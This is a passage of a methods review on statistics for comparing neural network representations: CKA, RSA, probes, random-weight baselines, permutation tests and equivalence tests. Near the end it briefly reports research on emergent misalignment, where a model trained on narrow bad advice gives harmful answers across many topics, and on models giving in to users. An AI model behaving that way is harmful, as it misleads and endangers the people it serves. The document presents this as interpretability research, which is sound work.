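Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. Projection-weighted CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly, then takes a weighted average of the correlations.

The definition of CKA explains its result. If one deletes some components and leaves the others as they are, the CKA between the old and new activations is

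CKA = √(Σ λₖ² over the components kept / Σ λₖ² over all components).

The corresponding Procrustes similarity has the same form with λₖ in place of λₖ², so it also gives large components more weight, but less so than CKA does. Suppose a layer has 768 components, as BERT's layers do, and the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k. Keeping only the 23 largest removes 97% of the components and 48% of the variance. This lowers the Procrustes similarity to 0.72, while CKA is still 0.99.

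In this test, probe accuracy, the partition-based statistic, was more informative than CKA. It fell by 17 percentage points before CKA distinguished the damaged layer from the same layer in an ordinary retrained network. The exact figures depend on the task and the threshold, because another probing task might rely on larger or smaller components, and a measure that gives retrained networks very high similarity scores will have a stricter threshold.

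CKA did better when the networks differed in other ways. Ding and colleagues collected sets of BERT models and layers, used the one with the highest accuracy on a task as a reference, and calculated how much each of the others differed from it in accuracy and in representation. The table shows the rank correlation between the two differences, so a high value means that the measure tracks differences in the accuracy of the network or a probe.

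| What varied | Accuracy compared | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Probe for film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Probe for film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random seed of further training | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds of all training | Sentence pairs involving numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

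Of the three measures, CKA was the best at tracking differences between layers and the worst at tracking deleted components. The 100 models in the third row shared a starting point and had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected part of this difference from activations on ordinary sentences alone.

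In the last row, every measure was at most weakly related to accuracy. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models' accuracies may have varied too little, or that randomness in both stages of training at once is harder to account for. Either way, a high similarity score would have been poor evidence that two of these models handle numbers equally well.

### The same distances with differently organized units

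Besides differences with small variance, RSA and CKA can miss differences in how layers distribute information across their units (the columns of the activation table), because both methods compare relations between inputs (the rows).

For example, suppose one unit responds only to pictures of a 3 and another only to pictures of a 7. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees produces two units that each respond to both digits. Rotation preserves the distances between pictures, so RSA and linear CKA between the two versions are 1. But the claim that the network has a separate unit for each digit would be true only of the first version.

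Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a difference of this kind by training small networks to recognize handwritten digits, some with an additional objective that pulled units with the same preferred digit toward the same pattern of responses. The units in networks trained with this objective formed distinct specialized groups, whereas those in the ordinary networks varied gradually. Both kinds of network were about 98% accurate.

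The researchers then compared both kinds with ordinary networks, using 20 training runs of each. To compare the organization of units, they used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which finds the best match between two tables of distances when the correspondence between their rows is unknown. They needed this because unit 5 in one network has no natural counterpart in another. They rescaled the result so that 1 means identical organization.

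| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is significant. For RSA and CKA, the standard errors are only 0.001 to 0.002, small enough to rule out a difference of 0.01 or more. With a much stronger version of the additional objective, RSA and CKA with the ordinary network fell to 0.90 and 0.94, while the similarity of units fell to 0.28.

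In the specialist networks, different digits also relied on less overlapping sets of units, and units with the same preferred digit were more strongly connected to each other, than in the ordinary networks. The evidence that the two kinds of network behaved differently is weaker. On heavily blurred images, the specialist networks were right 28% of the time on average and the ordinary ones 32%. This difference was just significant, but the difference at each individual level of blur was not.

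Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed RSA and CKA to establish that two networks use the same circuits. Their experiment shows how much the similarity measured by RSA and CKA can differ from similarity of circuits in trained networks. It used one small architecture and one objective. The objective changed both how sharply the units responded and how they were grouped, so it is unclear which change caused the functional differences. The measure that detected the change in organization compares units, whereas RSA and CKA compare inputs. That measure is also graded, so partitions were not needed to find the change.

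A second experiment in the same paper did separate the two families of statistics. It compared subsets of neurons with the full population, using recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. Some subsets covered the whole range of response types, and others came from a few narrow groups. RSA and CKA were close to their maximum for both kinds of subset in nearly every dataset. The measure that did differ was the accuracy of a classifier that labels each stimulus by its nearest neighbors. For one visual area, it dropped from 0.80 to 0.20 with the narrow subsets. This may be because the classifier depends on the smallest distances, while RSA and CKA depend mostly on the largest ones.

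### Clear categories with weak typicality

In the cases so far, the graded statistics measured the right property but gave it too little weight. A graded result can also be weak because the activations are arranged differently from the scale the researcher has in mind. Shani et al.'s study of word categories, mentioned earlier, is the best-documented example.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected 1,049 words in 34 categories from three 1970s psychological studies in which people had rated how typical each word is of its category. They used k-means to cluster the words' vectors from each of more than 40 language models, setting k to the number of human categories. The AMI between clusters and categories averaged about 0.45 for the vectors the models store for each token and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters,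 reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

An appendix that treats each psychological study separately gives much lower AMI values for the stored vectors, at 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and 0.02 to 0.04 for Llama 3 8B. These values are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The claim that clusters match human categories better than chance is safer than any specific figure for how closely they match.

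The researchers measured typicality as the cosine similarity between each word and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the rank order of these similarities with the human ratings. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Model and layer | Rosch 1973 (48 words) | Rosch 1975 (552 words) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, stored vectors | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
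| BERT-large, stored vectors | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, layer with the best clusters | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, stored vectors | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, layer with the best clusters | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Most of the newer models resemble Llama, with correlations below about 0.15. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, did better than all of them. Low statistical power may explain some null results for the 48 words, where a correlation has to reach nearly 0.3 to be significant, but it can't explain the results for the larger lists. With 552 words, a correlation of 0.09 is significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank.

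The layers whose clusters best matched human categories tended to correlate more weakly with typicality than the stored vectors did. AMI could not detect this because it does not depend on how items are arranged within a cluster, just as the perfect ARI in example C would have been the same for any order of the groups. Bolik and colleagues repeated the analysis with cosine similarity and also found weak correlations with typicality.

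Shani and colleagues conclude that language models miss much of the internal structure of human categories. The correlations support only the narrower claim that similarity to the category's name does not follow human typicality. Because this similarity weights every direction by its size, it could miss a typicality direction with a small share of the variance, like the hard feature in the two-task network. The name may also be a poor reference point, because people use the word "bird" in many sentences where the name of a particular bird would not fit. The captions of the detailed tables instead describe similarity to the center of the category, which would avoid this problem. A better test of whether the activations contain typicality information would be to train a regression to predict typicality from them and test it on categories left out of training.

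### Clear subjects with untested grading

Doimo and colleagues also found clear groups when they clustered exam questions, but their work provides no evidence that a graded statistic found no structure there. The five worked examples that raised the ARI from below 0.27 to 0.82 in Llama 3 8B also raised it to 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral 7B. In 75 of the 77 clusters at the 8B model's best layer, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject.

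The best match came very early, around the third or fourth of 32 layers in Llama 3 8B. Doimo and colleagues take this to mean that the examples help the model identify the subject sooner. Text shared between prompts could also explain an early match. Using examples drawn from other subjects would help to separate the two explanations.

The clusters contain some graded information. When the researchers merged them into a tree, as in the study of image networks, related subjects came together, with medicine near biology and statistics near computer science. The researchers did not compare this arrangement with a table of similarities between subjects, or apply RSA, CKA or regression to the subjects.

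RSA with same-or-different labels might well give a low score here despite the clear clusters, because same-subject pairs are rare, as same-phoneme pairs were in the speech study. With 57 subjects of equal size, fewer than 2% of pairs share a subject. Even if those pairs were two standard deviations closer than the rest, the correlation would be only 0.25.

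## Graded results that are artifacts

When clustering shows no structure and a graded statistic shows a strong relation, the graded statistic may be wrong. RSA, CKA and regression can all give high scores for untrained networks, for networks that rely on different features, and for samples with too few items. Fitting weights can also make the wrong network look like the best match.

### Information that untrained networks already carry

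A network with random weights still passes on information about its input. Each token has its own random vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words occur in it. A probe trained on these averages can learn that "awful" usually means a bad review, even though the network itself was never trained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. A correction for multiple tests solves that problem, but it does not help when an untrained network really does carry the information. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on B copies of the network with random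 weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

The paper used 100 copies in each of three experiments.

Linear probes for sentiment used BERT's average activations for each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer.

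This is itself a fairly weak null result. Each probe fit 768 weights to about 900 training sentences, so noise in the fit could easily have hidden an advantage of the trained network. The advantage also tended to grow in later layers. The experiment therefore leaves open whether training taught BERT anything about sentiment that a probe can detect, but it does show that accuracy above 50% was no evidence that it had.

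Part-of-speech probes on 500 sentences beat probes on copies with random weights only in BERT's middle layers, and by much less than they beat guessing the most common tag. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the tokens (for example, "the" is always an article) and remains after a pass through random layers.

The third experiment used Gurnee and Tegmark's place names with Pythia 160M, a small language model. This time the baseline kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the layers above them. A regression on the token vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers gave a slightly higher R² than the random ones, and the difference was very reliable: by the last layers it was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random copies.

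The token vectors are also a product of training, so the 0.45 is consistent with the model having learned something about geography, but it weakens the claim that the layers compute a map. Because the baseline did not randomize the token vectors, it is unclear how much of the 0.45 required training. Place names in the same country often share word parts, and a regression can learn to use these even if their vectors are random. Pythia 160M is more than 400 times smaller than the Llama 2 model that reached an R² of 0.91, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the 0.91 would remain above the same baseline in the larger model.

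Random-weights baselines reduce the apparent success of classification probes, such as those for sentiment and part of speech, as well as regressions. Some classification probes easily beat these baselines, as those in the moral study did.

The choice of what to randomize determines what a baseline can establish. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training contributed anything, and randomizing only the layers tests whether the layers did. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations predict the labels at all, a test that an untrained network may also pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random, but rotation leaves RSA, linear CKA and most linear probes unchanged, so it is useful mainly for testing claims about individual units.

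### Different features with similar distances

Even in trained networks, a high RSA score can come from the choice of test items rather than from shared features. Suppose one network represents only the size of objects, and another represents only their weight. If size and weight are normally distributed and correlate at 0.8 across the test items, the squared distances in the two networks correlate at 0.8², or 0.64, even though the networks have no feature in common. A correlation of −0.8 would also give 0.64, because squared distances don't depend on the sign of the correlation.

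Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* that such confounds can explain why image networks have high RSA scores with the visual cortex but fail to reproduce most findings from psychological experiments on vision. The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, by the same group, gives the statistics for experiments with a deliberately introduced confound.

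The researchers trained image classifiers on pictures in which a single pixel revealed the category. The networks learned to use the pixel and ignored nearly everything else, so they failed on pictures without it. The researchers also made the distances between categories, as measured by the pixel, correlate positively, negatively or not at all with the distances in the system they wanted to compare.

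One comparison used recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects. When the distances were positively correlated, the pixel-based networks had about the same RSA score as networks pretrained on natural photographs and fine-tuned on pictures without the pixel (p = 0.38 for the difference). The pixel-based networks scored lower when the distances were uncorrelated, and lower still when the correlation was negative. In a comparison with human brain data, the two kinds of network again had about the same score (p = 0.65).

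The main analysis used the distances between eight categories. Another version, which doesn't rely on a null result, used all 3,200 pictures individually. In that version, the pixel-based networks in the positive condition scored higher with the macaque data than the normal networks did.

These experiments show that a network can have a high RSA score while using a feature unrelated to how the brain recognizes objects. The researchers designed the confound to produce this result, so the experiments do not measure how often it happens. Dujmovic and colleagues argue that similar confounds are likely in the image sets researchers already use, which seems plausible but is harder to demonstrate.

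According to the supplement, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised this problem before RSA existed, as an objection to an earlier method of comparing representations. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog then has the same position in both people's minds but means different things to them.

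If the researcher knows what the confound is and can measure it, partial correlation can control for it. Let A and B be the distance tables of the two networks and C the distance table of the confound. The partial correlation is

r(A, B given C) = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)].

Suppose network A relies on the confound, C, and correlates with it at 0.9. Network B does not rely on C but represents something with a similar arrangement, so B and C correlate at 0.6. If that is the only connection between the networks, A and B correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and their partial correlation controlling for C is 0.

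Partial correlation fully removes a confound only if the confound is measured accurately. If the researcher's table correlates with the true one at only 0.8, its correlations with A and B fall to 0.72 and 0.48, and a partial correlation of 0.32 remains. A reader unaware of the measurement error could easily mistake this for real similarity. Partial correlation can also remove real similarity. If both networks represent the feature in C, controlling for it hides that they share it.

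Dujmovic and colleagues recommend changing the images so that the features no longer vary together. This also works when the confound is hard to measure. Removing the planted pixel was enough to make the RSA scores low in all three conditions.

The similarity of the inputs is a confound in every comparison. Similar photographs tend to produce similar activations even in networks with random weights, so two random networks can seem to be organized alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) uses regression to remove the similarity of the inputs from each network's table of pairwise similarities before computing CKA. In the first layer of two random ResNets, the adjusted score was 0.43, compared with 0.72 for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. The example used only 20 photographs, so part of the 0.43 may reflect the small sample rather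 than the photographs.

### CKA with few items and many dimensions

The upward bias that linear CKA gets from each item's pairing with itself depends on the numbers of items and dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for two unrelated tables of random numbers with n items and with p₁ and p₂ dimensions:

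CKA ≈ √[p₁ / (p₁ + n + 1)] · √[p₂ / (p₂ + n + 1)].

They tested this dependence by comparing a random table of 1,024 items in 1,024 dimensions with other random tables of the same items in 10 to 250,000 dimensions. The formula gives a CKA of 0.07 for 10 dimensions, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

The correction sets each item's pairing with itself to zero and adjusts the centering to match. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products after this step, Kᵢ the sum of row i in K, and K₊ the sum of the whole table. The unbiased estimate of how strongly the tables vary together is

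H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + K₊L₊ / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ KᵢLᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

and debiased CKA is

H(K, L) / √[H(K, K) · H(L, L)].

For unrelated networks, H(K, L) averages zero, so the score can be slightly negative. The ratio is still slightly biased, but far less so than the standard version.

Murphy and colleagues also compared two image networks with human brain recordings. The recordings were functional MRI for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, for 1,854. As a control, they shuffled the images in the brain data, so that a network's activation for one image was paired with the brain's response to another.

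With standard CKA, the correctly matched MRI data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled data, and the matched MEG data scored no higher. Debiased CKA was about zero for all the shuffled data and for the matched MEG data, but small and positive for the matched MRI data in early visual areas. A researcher using standard CKA without the shuffled control might therefore have reported that both networks resemble the MEG recordings.

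The bias also hid a real pattern. Only debiased CKA reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas correspond best to a network's early layers and later areas to its later layers. One reason may be that some brain areas supplied more measurements than others. On average, the primary visual cortex supplied 997 per image and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere supplied 112. By the formula above, random data with 997 measurements per image would score about twice as high as random data with 112.

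Shuffled brain data scored lower than random numbers, so Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA responds partly to a general structure in brain activity. A simpler explanation is that neighboring measurements in the brain are correlated, so the 997 measurements behave like a smaller number of independent dimensions. The formula then predicts a chance score that is lower but still above zero.

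### Why researchers must shuffle items rather than pairs

Shuffling the items also solves a problem with significance tests for RSA. The standard test for a correlation requires independent data points, but distances that share an item are not independent. If the 4,950 distances between 100 items were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of 1/√4,950, or 0.014.

Suppose two networks place the same 100 items at unrelated random positions, spread evenly over a line. The correlation between their squared distances then has a standard deviation of about 0.030, and the standard test would find a significant relation about a third of the time instead of the intended 5%. This false positive rate rises with more items, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. With 1,000 items, it would be about three-quarters.

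A valid test randomly reassigns one network's activations to the items and recalculates RSA. This reorders the rows and columns of one distance table together, so every shuffled table still contains distances between real points. Shuffling the distances individually would break the dependencies among them, so the chance scores would vary only as much as the standard test assumes.

The permutation test assumes that any item could have traded places with any other. This assumption fails if the items come in groups, such as several photographs of each object or several passages from each book. The researcher should then shuffle within the groups or move whole groups together, depending on the claim.

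Passing this test does not rule out a confound. The two networks that represent size and weight would pass easily, because their distances are related. The result also applies only to the items in the sample. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes methods that treat the items as a random sample, so that the conclusions extend to new items.

### Convergence between networks after recalibration

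*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that larger models had higher similarity scores. But larger models usually have more dimensions and more layers, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that both can raise the scores without any increase in similarity.

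More dimensions raise CKA through the bias described above, even if the networks really are somewhat similar. As the number of dimensions grows with the number of items fixed, the items become almost equally far apart, so the two tables become more alike. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a simple model CKA then approaches 1, whatever the true similarity.

More layers raise the score because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the best of four comparisons would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 16,384, for two networks with 128 layers each, would be about four standard deviations above it.

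Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, search all pairs of layers again and record the best score. The 95th percentile of these scores becomes the new zero point:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative.

If the best observed score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. Calibrating each pair of layers separately would not be enough, because the search would still favor deeper networks.

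They then repeated the original analysis with 1,024 images and their captions, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The table shows how strongly similarity correlated with the language models' performance ranking.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

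The last measure is the share of each item's ten nearest neighbors that are the same in both networks. For unrelated networks, this share averages 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the number of dimensions. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree about which items are close together but not about the overall arrangement. They found little evidence for global convergence but acknowledge that this is not evidence against it, and correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 leave room for a weaker trend.

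*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. Shared neighbors are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each network, it connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links the two trees share.

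After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. Across the pairs, the overlap had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the share of common neighbors, so the agreement isn't limited to small neighborhoods.

You and colleagues next gave less weight to shared neighbors and links whose lengths differed between the networks. At one setting, a 10% difference in length reduced the weight to 0.39. That setting left 39% of the original score for neighbors and 35% for links. Some loss was inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. The increase with model size also weakened as the requirement became stricter, for both neighbors and links, which is more informative than the loss itself.

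Neighbor lists and spanning trees record only whether two items are connected. Like partition-based statistics, they discard distances, although they are not partitions. Here they provided more reliable evidence for convergence than the graded measures, in which much of the trend was an artifact of model size.

### Fitted weights and the wrong model

Some researchers give each network a set of adjustable weights before comparing it with people or brains. This can reveal information that RSA and CKA miss, as in example B, but fitting the weights can also remove the differences the comparison was supposed to measure.

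Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the network that fits best is the right one. They used 20 vision models and a dataset in which people saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out. If X contains a model's activations, the fitted table of similarities is

S = XWWᵀXᵀ,

where W is a square table of adjustable weights. The model predicts that people will tend to pick the photograph outside the most similar pair. For a network with 1,000 units, W contains a million weights.

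Avitan and Golan first fitted every model to 4.5 million human choices. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as real people show. They fitted all 20 models, including the one that had generated the data, to these choices from scratch and selected the model that best predicted choices about new images. They ran 600 such simulations for each amount of data.

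Guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time. The fitted comparison did much better and improved with more data, but its accuracy leveled off below 80%, even with millions of choices. So in more than a fifth of the simulations, a model that had not generated the data predicted it best.

These errors occurred even though the researchers scored every model on images it had not seen during fitting, the usual safeguard against overfitting. The errors systematically favored some models over others, so averaging over more simulations would not remove them. Avitan and Golan link them mainly to how much the fitted weights changed the distances between images, and also to the number of effective dimensions after fitting.

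If a network has at least as many units as there are images, and the activations are linearly independent, the weights W can be chosen to produce any table of similarities. Every such network could therefore fit the same data perfectly. Testing on new images and penalizing large changes in W both limit this freedom, but the simulations suggest that they do not limit it enough.

This study scored models by the accuracy of their predicted choices, which is a partition-based statistic, so the problem comes from the fitted weights, not from using a graded score. A high fitted score is still good evidence that a network contains information that a linear transformation can use to predict human choices. It is much weaker evidence that the network organizes objects as people do, or that it does so better than another network with a slightly lower score.

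Researchers can make the fitting less flexible by using only one weight per unit, or they can use the original activations without any fitting. Avitan and Golan found a sharp trade-off, in which more flexible fitting predicts human choices better but makes the models harder to tell apart. Researchers can check beforehand how well they can tell the models apart by running the same kind of simulation with the planned models, fitting method and amount of data. If the wrong model often fits best in the simulation, a small difference in fit on the real data can't settle which model is right.

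## Choosing a statistic for a claim about a network

Many misleading results arise when a researcher supports a claim with a statistic that does not test it. It is therefore safer to state the claim before choosing the statistic.

### Seven claims

| Claim | Suitable statistic | What a null result permits one to say | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property can be read out | AUROC of a linear probe on new items, or R² for a quantity | This kind of probe, with this much training data, did not read the property | Shuffled labels and an untrained network |
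| The items fall into separate groups | Silhouette, or a method that looks for sparse regions between groups | This method found no gaps at the scales tried | The same analysis on artificial data without groups |
| The groups match a given taxonomy | ARI or AMI, with the cross-table | These clusters do not match these labels at this level of detail | Shuffled labels, several values of k and a second algorithm |
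| The property varies by degree | Regression within categories, or RSA with graded labels | The analysis found no differences of degree, though categories may be present | Comparison with a model that contains only categories |
| Two networks share a geometry | Debiased CKA, or RSA | The distances agree no better than chance on these items | Shuffled items and an untrained network |
| The network uses the property | Change in the output after an intervention on the activations | This change to the activations did not alter this output | An equally disruptive random change |
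| The property is absent | Equivalence test on a statistic that could detect it | Any effect of this form is smaller than a stated bound | A planted signal of known size |

For the first claim, a probe can detect properties that account for too little variance for RSA or CKA to pick up, and scoring the probe with AUROC avoids the problem of a shifted threshold. A null result is evidence only against linear readout, as the disc colors in Othello-GPT illustrate.

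To support a claim that activations form separate groups, a researcher needs to compare them with ungrouped data. Ungrouped data usually have a silhouette score near 0 in many dimensions, but the score can be high in few dimensions. For example, if k-means cuts an evenly filled line into two halves, the silhouette is 0.63, although the line has no gap. The researcher can draw artificial points from a single normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, cluster them in the same way and compare the scores. A higher score for the real activations rules out a single normal distribution, but a bent curve without gaps could also produce it. The researcher therefore also needs to check whether the regions between the clusters are sparser than the clusters themselves.

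Matching a taxonomy is different from having groups. Data can form clear groups that follow a different taxonomy from the researcher's, and points spread evenly along a line can give an ARI of 1 without forming any groups.

An overall R² is weak evidence that a network represents differences of degree, because a network that stores only a few categories can also score high. A better test subtracts each category's average from both the activations and the property before fitting the regression. If the network stores only the category, the activations have no information left for predicting the property, and R² on new items is 0 or below.

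A claim that two networks share a geometry covers mainly the directions with the most variance, as Ding and colleagues' deletion of components showed.

### Why use requires an intervention

Suppose a property shifts the activation x by a vector v, and the next step of the network computes a single number, u·x. The property then changes that number by u·v. If u and v are perpendicular, the change is zero, no matter how accurately a probe predicts the property.

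Probes, clustering, RSA and CKA are all computed from the activations and the labels, without using u. Changing only the weights after the layer could therefore make the network start or stop using the property, but these statistics at that layer would stay the same. Detecting the difference requires an experiment that changes the activation and measures the effect on the output.

A common experiment is activation patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, describes step by step. The researcher runs the network on one input and stores the activations, then runs it on a second, altered input. In a further run, the researcher replaces an activation with its stored counterpart and lets the later layers continue from there. To test one property, the researcher can replace only the part of the activation that lies along its direction. If v has length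 1,

new x = x + [v·(stored x − x)]v.

Any large disturbance to a network's activations may change its output, so an experiment that alters them needs a random change for comparison. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether language models can detect a concept that researchers add to their activations. Adding the concept's vector made a "yes" answer 21.1 percentage points more likely on average, whereas adding random vectors of the same length made it only 0.24 points more likely.

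Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that comparing a meaningful direction with a random one of equal length is too weak a standard. The random direction usually disturbs the network less, so the meaningful one looks more special than it is. Ferrara recommends scaling the random change until it affects the output as much as the meaningful one does. This is harder, and Ferrara achieved it for only one of eight models.

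An intervention can also affect more than the behavior being studied. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a language model that gives harmful answers on many topics after training on a narrow set of bad advice. Removing a small set of directions throughout that training reduced the share of harmful answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the original set also eliminated the narrow behavior that the training was meant to teach, so those directions matter for learning that behavior as well as for the spread to other topics.

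A null result from an intervention is also limited evidence, because the change may have been too small or other parts of the network may have compensated for it. Ferrara notes that this compensation can happen when researchers disable a component.

### Planting a signal and setting a bound

To claim that a property is absent, a researcher has to show that the analysis would have detected it. The procedure has five steps:

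1. State the claim, the statistic and the smallest effect that would matter, before analyzing the data.
2. Plant an artificial signal of known size in the real activations.
3. Measure how often the analysis detects it.
4. Report the result for the real labels with an interval.
5. Test whether the effect lies below the bound from step 1.

To plant a signal for a yes-or-no property, the researcher first shuffles the labels to remove any real relation between them and the activations. The researcher then shifts each activation by +α/2 or −α/2 along a unit vector v, depending on its shuffled label, so that the gap between the two classes is α. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a similar operation that adds α times a concept's direction to a language model's activations while the model is running, but saved activations are enough for testing a statistic.

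The researcher then repeats the whole analysis, including probe training and any search over layers or values of k. A few hundred repetitions with new shuffles and directions give the detection rate for each α. At α = 0, about 5% of the results should be significant. A much higher rate means the test is faulty.

The planted signal has to match the claim. For a property that varies by degree, the shift should be proportional to the label. For a comparison of two networks, the researcher can shuffle the items and add a shared pattern to both sets of activations. The direction v of the planted signal also matters, because a probe depends on the gap relative to the spread along v, while k-means, RSA and CKA depend on the signal's share of the total variance. It helps to report both quantities.

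Even when the planted shift is a good match, the detection rate is probably too high, because the planted shift is the same for every item in a class, whereas a real property may affect the activations differently in different contexts.

The last step is an equivalence test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that the researcher should choose and justify the smallest effect of interest before seeing the data. The test then checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus that effect. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. For a probe's AUROC on new items, usually only the upper limit matters.

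### A constructed example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer contains information about whether a sentence comes from a British or an American newspaper. The researcher has 3,000 sentences, half from each country, and uses 2,000 to train a probe and 1,000 to test it. Each activation has 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 5 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher decides in advance that an AUROC below 0.55 would be too small to matter.

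K-means with two clusters gives an ARI of 0.00, and the probe gives an AUROC of 0.508. Neither differs significantly from chance.

The researcher next plants gaps of different sizes along coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows approximately what the probe would do.

| Planted gap | Average AUROC | Share of runs significantly above 0.5 | Share of runs at or below 0.508 |
|---|---|---|---|
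| 0 | 0.500 | 5% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.506 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.523 | 36% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.547 | 81% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.575 | 99% | Below 0.1% |

The probe has good power for a gap of 0.3, which is a weak signal. Even knowing the right direction would let someone classify only 56% of sentences correctly. k-means would miss every gap in the table, because it splits the sentences along the coordinate with a standard deviation of 5. The planted gap would have to reach about 8 before k-means split along it instead. The ARI of 0.00 is therefore no evidence against any of these signals.

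With 500 test sentences per class, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.018, and the 90% interval runs from 0.478 to 0.538. The upper limit is below 0.55, so the probe passes the equivalence test (p ≈ 0.01).

The researcher can conclude that this probe's AUROC is below the bound. The last column of the table shows that a gap of 0.3 in the activations would rarely produce an AUROC as low as 0.508, so the data are strong evidence against a gap of that size. A gap of 0.2 would do so in about a fifth of runs, so it remains possible. The information could also be encoded nonlinearly or be at another layer.

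If the test set had contained only 200 sentences, the same AUROC of 0.508 would have had an interval from 0.441 to 0.575. That interval includes 0.55, so the result would have been inconclusive.

A shortcut for step 3 is to calculate the effect that a test detects with 80% power as 2.8 times the standard error, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does. In the example this is 0.05, or an AUROC of 0.55, which agrees well with the planted signals. But the formula does not give the size of the activation gap that produces that AUROC, because this depends on how much training data the probe had.

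### Bounds chosen before and after the results

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a test of whether language models give in to users, using a bound of ±4.5 percentage points set in advance. One result met that bound (p = 0.0415), which the paper reports as its only confirmed null. For another condition with fewer items, the data could support only a bound of ±15.2 points, and the paper calls that result unresolved.

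*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on language models, used a bound of ±7 points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five intervals fell inside it, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory. This caution is justified because a bound chosen after the results are known can be made wide enough to contain any interval.

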